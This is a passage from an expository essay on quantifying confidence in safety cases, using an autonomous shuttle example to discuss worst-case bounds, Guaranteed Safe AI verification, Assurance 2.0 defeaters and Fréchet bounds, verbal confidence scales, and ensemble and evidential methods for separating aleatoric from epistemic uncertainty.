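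The flat prior is part of the problem. Before the theorem appeared, Andrew Gelman, himself a Bayesian, complained in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that priors meant to express ignorance tend to produce conclusions that are too strong, and that adding real information often weakens those conclusions. The shuttle's engineers could use what they know about where pedestrians walk. People near a crossing are much more likely to be in the shuttle's path than a flat prior over the whole street implies.

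The critics still have a point even when the prior is accurate. Suppose that one in 200 close passes with a calculated collision probability of 0.5% ends in a collision. The operator's probabilities are then right on average, but every pass that ends in a collision was rated 99.5% safe. A medical test that always gives the result "healthy" has much the same record for a rare disease. A low collision probability is reassuring only if the data were good enough to reveal a collision course. Cunen and colleagues report that experienced analysts already treat a high collision probability as a warning but do not treat a low one as a guarantee of safety.

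### Sets of world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The proposal combines a world model with a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects of the system are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the risk, that outsiders can check.

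The world model has to handle Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a probability. Formally, it therefore gives a set of probability distributions for what may happen after each action. Special cases include precise models, which have only one distribution in each set, and the interval models that engineers build from samples.

Suppose the engineers know that the road is dry on 90% of trips and icy on 10%, but have no idea how often pedestrians will step out in front of the shuttle. If somebody steps out, the shuttle hits them with a probability of one in a million on a dry road and one in 1,000 on ice. The verifier averages over the road conditions, which have probabilities, and assumes the worst about the pedestrians, which is that somebody steps out on every trip:

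0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001.

The shuttle then hits a pedestrian on at most about one trip in 10,000, however people behave, if the other figures are right and at most one person steps out per trip. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this especially for human behaviour, because a model that predicted people accurately would probably be too complicated for anyone to inspect. The engineers can list the ways a person might behave and require a proof for each. They can also use precise models for parts they understand well, such as sensors.

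The set may still leave out what actually happens. Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this in a footnote. Suppose a proof shows that the system stays safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most e per step. The system then stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, that is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

The figure is a minimum because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. This is the conservative bound x + y − xy again. Here y is zero, because the proof rules out failure within the model, and x is the roughly 10% chance that the model is wrong at some point.

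If the shuttle takes ten decisions a second, those 1,000 steps last less than two minutes. A 20-minute trip has 12,000 steps, so a claim of at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 trips would require an e of about one in 12 million. The engineers would need about 36 million steps without a model error, or roughly 3,000 trips, to show this from driving data alone at the 95% confidence level. They would need about the same number of trips without a dangerous failure to support the claim by testing the shuttle directly, without any proof.

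The proof can still be useful, because model errors often show up before anybody gets hurt. If a pedestrian runs faster than the model allows, a monitor can detect this and switch to a simpler backup system that stops the shuttle safely. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitoring. But models are probably wrong far more often than shuttles crash, so 3,000 trips without a model error may be harder to achieve than 3,000 without a dangerous failure.

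Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. That is an advantage, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, which shows that good models are possible. This is less convincing, because the predictions may be encoded in a neural network that no auditor can interpret. Finally, they expect progress in AI to make proofs much easier to produce. That would allow engineers to verify more complicated systems against more detailed models, but it would not reduce the chance that a given model is wrong.

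### Whether loose bounds can guide decisions

Bishop and colleagues themselves call the bound without any operating experience too conservative to be useful. A town that relied on it would compare 0.001 for design A with about 0.1 for design B, and reject a shuttle that is probably a thousand times safer. After about 40 clean trips, though, B's bound falls below A's figure. The town then knows that a short trial would be enough to make B the better choice for the next trip even on the most pessimistic reading of its engineers' statement. (This takes A's engineers at their word that they know its failure rate exactly, which a cautious official would question as well.)

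Excessive caution also harms people. If the town rejects the shuttle, people will travel some other way, perhaps in a bus whose driver gets tired. Comparing the shuttle's worst case with the bus's average accident rate would be unfair. Predictive probabilities, if anyone can supply them, are the better guide for choosing between the two, while the worst-case bound is more useful for deciding how many shuttles to start with.

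Bishop and colleagues intend the bound for one part to go into the safety case for a larger system, but a bound that is cautious for one calculation can be wrong for another. Using the bound of 0.1009 for every trip would imply that 1,000 clean trips in a row are practically impossible. But under the claim "90% sure of at most one in 1,000", the chance is at least 33%, because a shuttle that meets the claim may well complete them. If two braking systems share a doubt, squaring the bound gives too low a chance that both fail, as squaring the mean does. Engineers therefore have to work out the worst case for the whole system, keeping track of which parts share a doubt.

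The most direct way to tighten a loose bound is to ask the assessor for another belief. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend safety arguments with fallback claims, which give a weaker limit that probably holds if the main one turns out to be wrong. If the assessor who is 90% sure of "at most one in 1,000" is also 99% sure of "at most one in 100", the worst case becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.012,

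or one trip in 85 instead of one in ten, before the shuttle has made a single trip. Experts are poor at judging the extreme ends of a distribution, however, so an official should ask what the 99% rests on before using it.

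## The case for reasons and verbal grades instead of a number

Some safety engineers think the reasons behind a claim of "99% sure" matter more than the number. A safety argument has many parts that can fail separately, and a single number for the whole does not show which part is weak.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give an example with probabilities that they admit are "plucked from the air". Assessors calculate a 99.49% probability that some software is correct after it passes its tests, but the same assumptions make it 98.5% likely to be correct before anyone tests it. Faulty software has a 33% chance of passing, partly because the testers' "oracle", their means of judging whether an output is right, is unreliable. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is clear enough to test against, that chance falls to 13%. The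 tests are then much more informative, but the final probability only rises from 99.49% to 99.85%.

Relying on numbers can also lead decision-makers to overlook warnings from people who know where the weak part is. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated this doubt.

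### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases. Barrett and colleagues have since applied it to advanced AI. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence in a safety case by checking the logic of its argument, estimating probabilities, searching for reasons the argument might fail, and examining the risks that remain.

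The logic matters most. Each step should be deductive, which means that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Many safety arguments don't meet this standard. If engineers argue that a shuttle is safe because it copes with ice, fog and pedestrians, they only show that its safety is plausible. To make the step deductive, they have to add a "side claim" that there are no other hazards, and support it with evidence such as a careful hazard analysis. This makes the doubt about unknown hazards explicit, so an assessor can challenge the claim.

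A sound argument also needs true premises, and people can't be certain of those. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the assessors have considered all credible objections and are confident that none remains that would change the decision.

They call such objections defeaters. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, for example because all the test trips took place in a dry summer. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle sliding through a crossing. The engineers have to refute each defeater, change the shuttle or the argument, or knowingly accept the doubt. Until they do, the claim counts as unsupported but not as false, since summer testing doesn't show that a shuttle is dangerous in winter. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to argue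 that the system is unsafe, which is the easier job because one strong defeater is enough.

The doubts that the engineers accept get a verbal grade:

| Grade of residual risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt is already too risky, so the engineers have to deal with it |
| Minor | One is acceptable, but many together might not be |
| Manageable | A group of minor risks whose number and combined severity are acceptable |
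| Negligible | Even many of the same kind don't matter |

Only manageable and negligible risks may remain at the end. For example, if people have to review a software tool's warnings by hand, ten might be acceptable but not 100.

Probability is secondary in this approach. When a claim includes a probability, as in "at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 trips", the engineers argue for it like any other claim. They can also use probabilities to estimate their confidence in each part of a sound argument, so that they can compare two arguments or decide where more work would help most. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the absolute values of these estimates mean little.

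Indefeasibility is a demanding standard, but a team can refute only the defeaters it has thought of. Two careful teams may also disagree about which objections are credible, as the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study did. Assurance 2.0 would have required the uneasy reviewers to say what might turn up, which helps only if they can do so.

### Two branches for a tested component

Bloomfield and Rushby show how the method changes an argument about a tested component. An analyst first reads a test report and concludes, with some confidence, that the component's failure probability is below a stated limit. This step mixes what happened in the tests with what the results imply, so the analyst splits it in two. The report supports the claim "passed N tests", and the analyst then uses a statistical theory to draw the conclusion about failure probability from that claim.

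The analyst then asks whether an unreliable component could also have passed N tests. Almost any component will eventually pass N tests if the testers ignore its failures. The analyst therefore has to change the claim to "N successive demands without failure, and no other failures".

A reviewer now asks how anyone knows that the testers did their work properly. In response, the argument divides into two branches:

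| | Aleatoric branch | Epistemic branch |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the component pass enough tests? | Can we trust the tests? |
| Claims | N successive demands without failure, and no others; the statistical theory applies | The oracle is sound; the test procedure is sound; the tested software is the software in use |
| Remedy for doubt | More tests | Checks on the oracle, the procedure and the software version |

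The branch names follow Bloomfield and Rushby's usage, not the more common one. Under either naming, the shuttle operator's 99% from 4,602 clean trips belongs only in the left branch.

Evidence in the right branch can look stronger than it is. Suppose the oracle performed well on the previous version of the software, and the requirements have since changed slightly. Its good record is equally likely whether or not it can judge the changed requirements, so it is no evidence on that point. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They usually accept a rough verbal answer.

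### Assurance uncertainty in machine learning

Neural networks make this kind of argument much harder. Engineers can normally explain why a conventional braking system should work, because they designed it to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, warn that finding such reasons after the fact may be infeasible for a system that uses machine learning, because the system lacks the structure that could provide them.

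In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), Burton and Herd relate assurance uncertainty to the complexity of the models and their tasks, and look for places where a safety argument relies on assertions that may not have been justified. Suppose a shuttle's pedestrian detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in a set of test images. The engineers assert a context when they describe the streets where the shuttle will run. They assert that the images are good evidence about pedestrians on those streets. They also assert an inference, that few missed pedestrians in single images will mean few dangerous trips. The figure of one in 1,000 does not measure how well founded these assertions are.

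Burton and Herd conclude that engineers need qualitative arguments as well as quantitative evidence, and must keep refining the argument once the system is in use. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask what it would take to assure AI-based systems to the same standard as conventional ones. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in the safety arguments and combine several extensions to existing methods. They say only that these extensions "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. This work helps engineers identify doubts, but an official would still have to decide how much the doubts matter.

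### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Many researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a safety case by assigning a confidence figure to each piece of evidence and combining the figures step by step. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined 12 such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They changed some details in the inventors' published examples and checked whether the results still made sense. For nine of the methods, they found a case where the results did not make sense. The other three had no suitable example to modify.

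One of their counterexamples concerns a method by Ayoub and colleagues, which gives each piece of evidence one score for how far it is sufficient and another for how far it is insufficient. Suppose a system has 21 hazards. The evidence that the engineers have dealt with each of the first 20 gets a sufficiency score of 0.8, and the evidence for the last gets 0.81. With equal weights, the overall score is

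(20 × 0.8 + 0.81) / 21 ≈ 0.800.

Now suppose the evidence for one hazard turns out to be terrible, with a sufficiency of 0.05 and an insufficiency of 0.9. The overall score becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.81) / 21 ≈ 0.765.

The method accepts the system in both cases. A shuttle whose engineers have probably failed to deal with black ice would score almost as well as one without this problem, because the 20 other hazards outweigh it in the score.

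How one divides up the hazards also affects the result. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the same method led to rejecting the argument instead of accepting it.

Another method put confidence in a system's safety at 89.5%, given 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. A third method rates the people who checked a hazard list on whether they were independent and whether there is information about their competence. Two engineers could therefore get the top rating even if that information showed a long history of incompetence.

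The evidence for the methods was weak. One team tested its method on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to set the method up. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that until there is strong evidence that such a method works, nobody should rely on it to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They add that a number can be riskier than a verbal judgment of the same quality, because it looks more precise.

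They did not test verbal judgments, however. Some of the 12 methods start from verbal ratings, such as a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The error in the 21-hazard example came from averaging, which verbal grades don't prevent. An assessor who mentally averages 20 "highs" and one "very low" could overlook the black ice just as easily.

### The reply, and Fréchet bounds

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of these counterexamples arise because the methods apply their arithmetic to unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, assessors check the logic first. They would not accept the claim about the neglected hazard as true, so they would fix the problem before anyone calculated an average.

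Their calculations also depend on how the smaller claims support the larger one. Suppose a safety case rests on three claims, and the assessor is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in them. If all three have to be true, the doubts are 10%, 15% and 20%. In the worst case these doubts never overlap and add up to 45%, so the assessor can be at least 55% confident that all three claims hold. In the best case they overlap completely, and the confidence is 80%, that of the weakest claim. These limits are Fréchet bounds, which hold however the claims depend on one another. For n claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, they are

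max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ).

The three claims might instead support the conclusion in other ways:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true; dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | at least 0.55 |
| All must be true; independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Each covers a different third of the possible cases | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
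| Each is enough alone; dependence unknown | the largest of the three | at least 0.9 |
| Each is enough alone; doubts independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The same three figures can give a confidence anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, so the number means little to someone who hasn't seen the argument behind it.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the calculation in the top row as a cautious option. They no longer do so for general use, because the result is always very low for a large argument and barely depends on the argument's structure. It can still be informative for a small argument. Suppose an assessor of the shuttle accepts the 99% from 4,602 clean trips as a degree of belief. The assessor is also 98% sure of each of four further claims: the oracle, the procedure and the software version were right, and the trips were like real ones. The doubts add up to at most 1% + 4 × 2%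 = 9%, so the assessor can be at least 91% confident in the result. Three times as many clean trips would reduce the 1% almost to zero, but would raise the minimum confidence only to 92%.

If we read the scores for the 21 hazards as probabilities, the claim that the engineers have dealt with all of them can't be more probable than its weakest part, which is 0.05. An average is right when only one of the cases will occur, as when a trip takes place on a dry, wet or icy road. But Bloomfield and Rushby also use it for arguments over hazards, and they admit that it would give a high figure in this example. Their defence therefore depends on the check that comes first. A claim at 5% would probably fail that check, but one at 80% might pass. With 20 claims at 99% and one at 80%, the average is about 98%, although the chance that all 21 are true is at most 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the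 calculation helps assessors notice such a claim, but this is true only if assessors look at the separate figures and not just the overall one.

Multiplying confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the hazard list is complete is a better way to handle an incomplete list. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, the result is 76.5% when the assessor is 85% sure that the list is complete, and 0.09% when the assessor is only 0.1% sure.

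The same multiplication can go wrong elsewhere. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 90% and get 89.5%. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, even though the analysis supports the same claim. The bound for claims that are each enough alone would give at least 95%. So the new method can still produce implausible results. It also has yet to pass the kind of empirical test that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

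### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), from the Norwegian assurance company DNV and two universities, would leave out the numbers. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, they let an assessor call a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports it. The evidence must come from a trusted source and a recognised method, point consistently in one direction even after a search for counterevidence, and have an uncontroversial interpretation. Otherwise the claim is "uncertain", unless the engineers can safely treat it as an assumption, for example because they can monitor it.

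They apply this to software that looks for cracks in photographs. The developers want to claim that it is as good as an expert who inspects the structure close up. In tests, it found cracks as well as experts did in the same photographs, and the knowledge behind this result is strong. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. Until someone settles this, the comparison doesn't justify the main claim, which stays uncertain however good the test results are.

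This rules out the mistake in the 21-hazard example, because one uncertain hazard makes the whole claim uncertain. But the rule treats serious and tiny doubts alike, and most real safety cases contain some doubt. Hafver and colleagues see this as a reason to keep improving the safety argument, and say nobody should accept it while uncertainties remain. However, a town choosing between a shuttle whose safety is in doubt and a bus with a tired driver may not be able to wait until the doubt is resolved. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real case.

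### The climate panel's scales and ICD 203

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have long had to report both how likely something is and how good the evidence is. Vague words for likelihood can be dangerous. Officials read "fair chance" in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, as Bloomfield and Rushby mention. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore defines its words for likelihood in its 2010 guidance to authors, and the US Director of National Intelligence does the same in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from 2015.

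| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
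| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

Confidence has its own scale of five levels, from very low to very high. IPCC authors choose a level after rating the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Confidence should increase with evidence and agreement, but there is no fixed formula. Under the guidance, authors should not interpret confidence as a probability. The panel's earlier guidance had defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made it hard to tell apart from "likely".

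An IPCC author may use both scales in one sentence, as in "very likely (high confidence)". Likelihood terms normally go with findings that have high or very high confidence. The guidance advises authors to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and to explain why they include them.

ICD 203 is stricter and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. It also discourages mixing its two sets of likelihood terms, one of which uses "likely" where the other uses "probable". Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. The agencies usually grade it as high, moderate or low. To keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, the makers of design B might write: "The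 shuttle probably fails on at most one trip in a million. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because nobody has built a similar shuttle before."

The likelihood words are of little use for safety claims. One failure in 1,000 trips and one in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, and both are below the lowest range on the ICD 203 scale. Engineers would have to state the failure probability as a number and borrow only the words for confidence, although experiments show that readers don't always interpret such words as writers intend.

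### Calculating with a grade, and checking it

The main objection to verbal grades is that nobody can put them into a risk calculation. To calculate design B's predictive probability, an official needs a number for the engineers' doubt. Suppose the engineers report only "high confidence" that the design fails on one trip in a million, and say that otherwise it fails on one in 100. An official who takes "high" to mean 80% gets a risk of about one in 500, while another who takes it to mean 99% gets about one in 10,000.

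Grades are also hard to combine without thinking of numbers. In their early work on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested that a conclusion resting on 15 to 25 high-confidence claims might itself get medium confidence. This is reasonable if "high" means 99%, because 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82. If it means 90%, the result is 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, which few people would call medium. They later gave an example of a scale for judging evidence in which "very confident" stands for 0.99 and "confident" for 0.9. A published scale like this would let the official calculate, but would also bring back much of the false precision that the words were meant to avoid.

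Another objection is that nobody can check whether verbal grades are calibrated, because a grade such as the IPCC's "high confidence" doesn't imply how often claims should turn out true, whereas "90%" implies about nine times in ten. A regulator could still check whether high-confidence claims in past safety cases failed less often than low-confidence ones. If they didn't, the grades would be worthless. This check would take a long record, because most systems never have a serious accident, but so would checking numerical confidence.

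Graydon and Holloway propose tests for numerical methods that would work equally well for verbal grades. Results should be similar when different assessors judge the same argument, and when different but acceptable arguments are made for the same system. Confidence should also be lower for systems that go on to have accidents. They point out that agreement is not enough, since a method that always gave "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

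The reasons behind a grade are useful even if the grade fails these tests. An official who hears only that the makers of design B are 90% sure can accept the shuttle, reject it or ask for more trips. If the official learns that the remaining doubt is about black ice, the official has better options, such as winter tests on a closed track or a rule that the shuttle stays in the depot in freezing weather.

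## Whether learned models can tell the two uncertainties apart

Many doubts, unlike the one about black ice, arise only during a trip, when the shuttle's neural network has to interpret a scene that no engineer has reviewed. It would help to know which kind of uncertainty is involved. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a clear picture of an unfamiliar object and a picture in which something hides the object. A person can probably identify the unfamiliar object, so the uncertainty about it is epistemic. Nobody can identify the hidden one from that picture, so that uncertainty is aleatoric, and the only remedy is to take another picture. A shuttle that could tell the two apart would ask a remote operator about the unfamiliar object and slow down for the hidden one.

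Researchers disagree about whether neural networks can do this, and some doubt that there are two separate uncertainties to find.

### A pedestrian and a bus

In their structural safety paper *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric otherwise. The label therefore depends on the model and on what the modeller can do to reduce the uncertainty.

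Suppose the shuttle's camera sees a person standing at the kerb, and records show that 5% of people who stand there step into the road. For a network that sees only the person, this is plain chance. A million more recordings would make the 5% more precise but would not show who is about to cross. Then the engineers add a camera that covers the far side of the road, and it turns out that people cross to catch their bus. With a bus approaching, 41% of them step out, and otherwise only 1% do. A bus is approaching one time in ten, so the average is still

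0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05.

Nobody on the street behaves differently, but the shuttle can now foresee part of what used to look random.

The engineers could go on adding information for a long time. Most risk analysts treat the date of the next earthquake as aleatoric, although someone who could measure the stress in every rock might be able to predict it. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 review in ICLR Blogposts, applies the argument to chatbots. A chatbot that must answer an ambiguous question at once can't reduce its uncertainty about what the user meant, but one that may ask a follow-up question can. Similarly, a shuttle can reduce its uncertainty if it has time to slow down and look again.

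The chances also have to be estimated from data. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past measurements, so their model of the randomness also has epistemic uncertainty. The 41% for people with a bus coming is uncertain in the same way.

The distinction is still useful. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen recommend making it within a given model because it shows which uncertainties the modeller could reduce. Once engineers have fixed a network's inputs and design, they can ask how much of its uncertainty would disappear with unlimited training data.

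Whether a learned model can tell the two uncertainties apart also depends on how they are defined. The ICLR review lists nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. Suppose a network is too simple to represent how people behave near a bus stop. Some researchers count the resulting error as aleatoric because more data won't correct it, while others count it as epistemic because a better network would. The second usage is preferable for a safety claim, since engineers can reduce the error and shouldn't report it as chance.

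### Noise predictions, ensembles and evidential networks

To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, engineers can train a network to predict its own noise. Suppose the network predicts how far across the road a pedestrian will be in two seconds. For each input x it gives a position μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

(y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + ½ ln σ²(x),

where y is the pedestrian's actual position. The first term penalises errors, but less so if the network predicted a large variance. The second term penalises large variances, so the network can't simply predict one every time. If the prediction is 2 metres off, the loss is 2.0 with a variance of 1, about 1.2 with a variance of 4, and about 1.5 with a variance of 16. The best variance is 4, the square of the error. Over many similar scenes, the network learns the average squared error.

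This method is convenient because it doesn't require labels for how noisy each scene is. But the squared error includes mistakes that a better network would not make, so the training signal is not enough to distinguish an erratic pedestrian from a predictable one whom the network models badly. The predicted variance can also be unreliable in unfamiliar scenes, because the training data did not determine it there.

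Engineers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task, and treat disagreement among the models as a sign of that uncertainty. They typically train only five to ten networks, each from a different random starting point, because each one takes a lot of computation. Dropout takes less because it needs only one network. The engineers switch off a random selection of the network's units, record the prediction, and repeat this, for example 50 times.

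If each member of the ensemble predicts a position and a variance, the average of the variances estimates the aleatoric part and the variance of the positions estimates the epistemic part. Suppose four networks place an adult pedestrian at 1.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2 metres, each with a variance of 0.25. The aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0.02. If the same networks place a child on an electric unicycle at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres with the same variances, the aleatoric part is still 0.25 but the epistemic part rises to 1.25. The same formula split the variance in the number of failures for designs A and B, but here the networks' predictions replace the engineers' beliefs.

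Evidential networks are meant to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs a distribution over the possible class probabilities instead of a single probability for each class. With two classes, this distribution usually has two parameters that work like counts of past observations. Counts of 2 and 2 give an average probability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while counts of 200 and 200 give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.025.

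The trouble is that no training example comes with the right counts attached. A common loss function is

E[ln(1/π_y)] + λ × (distance from a flat distribution),

where π_y is the probability of the correct class, the average E is over the network's own distribution, and the "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards the network for believing in the correct class, and the second pulls it back towards treating all probabilities as equally likely. The engineers choose λ.

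Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out which distribution minimises losses of this kind. For the loss above, the best count for a class is 1 + η/λ, where η is the true probability of that class. If the true probabilities are 50% each and λ is 0.1, the counts are 6 and 6, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14. The formula does not include the amount of training data, so the network would still output the same "epistemic" uncertainty after a billion examples. The engineers could halve or double it by changing λ.

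That seems a decisive objection to reading the counts as a measure of knowledge, but the networks still have some use. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many authors report state-of-the-art results with them on tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues think the networks are better understood as detectors of such inputs. They also propose training several models on resampled data and teaching a single evidential network to imitate the models' disagreement, which gives better estimates but takes more computing.

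Other methods measure how far a scene lies from the training data. Conformal prediction only adjusts the size of a margin and does not identify where the uncertainty comes from.

### Splitting the entropy

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person will step into the road, ensembles usually split the entropy. If the probability of "yes" is p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

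The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is 0 nats if the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats when yes and no are equally likely.

Suppose M members give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with the average q. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, H(q). Since q is the average of the p_m, we can write

H(q) = (1/M) Σ [−p_m ln q − (1 − p_m) ln(1 − q)].

In each term, −ln q equals −ln p_m + ln(p_m / q), and the same works for 1 − q. Substituting these gives

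H(q) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ D_m,

D_m = p_m ln(p_m / q) + (1 − p_m) ln((1 − p_m) / (1 − q)).

D_m is zero if member m agrees with the average and positive otherwise. The total uncertainty therefore equals the members' average entropy, which researchers interpret as aleatoric, plus their disagreement, which they interpret as epistemic.

| Probabilities from the members | Total (nats) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
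|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.01, half 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| All 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The split is attractive because it distinguishes cases with the same average probability, such as the top two rows, where the average is 0.5. Members that all give 0.5 model the person's behaviour as a coin toss, whereas members that give 0.01 or 0.99 model it as predictable but give conflicting predictions.

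Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the split in the third row, which makes 72% of the uncertainty aleatoric. Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 usually represent complete ignorance, as before any training, so one would expect nearly all of the uncertainty to be epistemic. Disagreement is greatest when half the members are certain of "yes" and the other half are certain of "no", although such an ensemble has ruled out every probability in between. The ICLR review uses this case to show how much the definitions differ. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement but close to zero if measured by counting the remaining possibilities.

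Wimmer and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but they object that disagreement measures conflict, not ignorance. For a shuttle, conflict may well be more useful to detect, because one more look could resolve it. But disagreement and average entropy can add up to at most 0.693, so they can't both be high. If an unfamiliar object appears in thick fog and the average entropy is near that limit, disagreement must be close to zero.

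The irreducible part of the split is also only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. Before a coin has been tossed, a model that treats all its possible biases as equally likely puts the irreducible part at 0.5 nats. The correct value is 0.693 if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found large errors of this kind even in very simple models that were certain to learn the truth eventually. The errors shrank as the data grew, but they could still be large for a shuttle in a situation it has rarely met.

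Bickford Smith and colleagues also found that models learned better when new training examples were chosen by disagreement than by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be the better estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that disagreement tracks what a model will learn from the next example more closely than what it could learn in the long run.

### Evidence from benchmarks

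*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is probably the largest test of the entropy split. It reimplements 19 methods and tests them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions that can be split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 would mean that both put the images in exactly the same order from least to most uncertain. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

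Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most. In applied work, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used different methods for the two estimates to keep them apart, yet their rank correlation reached 0.91 in one model. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), on signals from optical pulse sensors, accepts that some correlation is inevitable but advises caution in using the separate estimates to diagnose a model.

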